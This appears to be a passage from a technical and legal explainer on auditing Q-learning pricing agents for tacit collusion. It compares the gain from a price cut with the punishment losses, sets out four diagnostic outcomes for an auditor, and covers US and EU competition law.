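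When two sellers both charge 2.00, a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent gains 0.39 times the Nash profit in the first period. The next table compares this gain with the losses over the following eight periods at δ = 0.95. The last row assumes that no seller can charge less than 1.43, as on the Q-learners' grid. This price floor makes the worst punishment 0.204 per period.

| Response to the cut | Later loss | Net gain from the cut |
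|---|---|---|
| Agents trained against the copying rival | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Agents trained against the cheating rival, fifth run | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Agents trained against the cheating rival, first run | 0.57 | −0.18 |
| Permanent return to the Nash price | 3.17 | −2.77 |
| Worst punishment | 3.71 | −3.32 |

Credible threats could make this cut very costly, but the agents used less than a sixth of the available punishment even in the first run. An auditor who relied on V* alone would have greatly overestimated the deterrent.

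The comparison can lead to four conclusions.

- **The maximum credible loss is smaller than the gain.** No threat among rational sellers can deter the cut. If a forced cut loses money anyway, the payoff table or δ may be wrong, or the sellers may be using a punishment that isn't credible.
- **The observed loss is smaller than the gain, but the maximum is larger.** Threats could hold the price, but these agents don't make them strong enough. Something else explains the high price.
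- **The observed loss is at least as large as the gain and within the maximum.** The response deters this cut. The auditor should repeat the test with other cuts, especially the most profitable one.
- **The observed loss is larger than the maximum.** The response deters the cut, but it can't be part of an equilibrium, so at least one owner could earn more by changing its agent.

Two of Tran and Yu's agents illustrate the last case. These copies had learned such aggressive price wars that they drove each other to a price of zero in 38 of 40 sessions. At that price, each loses about 0.5 per period, which it could avoid by charging more.

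The auditor should use the same range of δ here as for V*. The result also depends on the length of the observation window. In the first run against the cheating rival, the loss from the price cut grew from 0.18 over nine periods to 0.35 over 21 because prices didn't recover.

### What competition law asks

Proof that an agent punishes price cuts would not establish the agreement that US law requires. According to Hartline and colleagues, courts may infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence of tacit collusion only if further evidence tends to rule out independent action. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Third Circuit's casino-hotel case, the alleged link between the hotels was their shared software provider. Under the European Union's rules on jointly dominant firms, evidence of punishment could matter even without an agreement.
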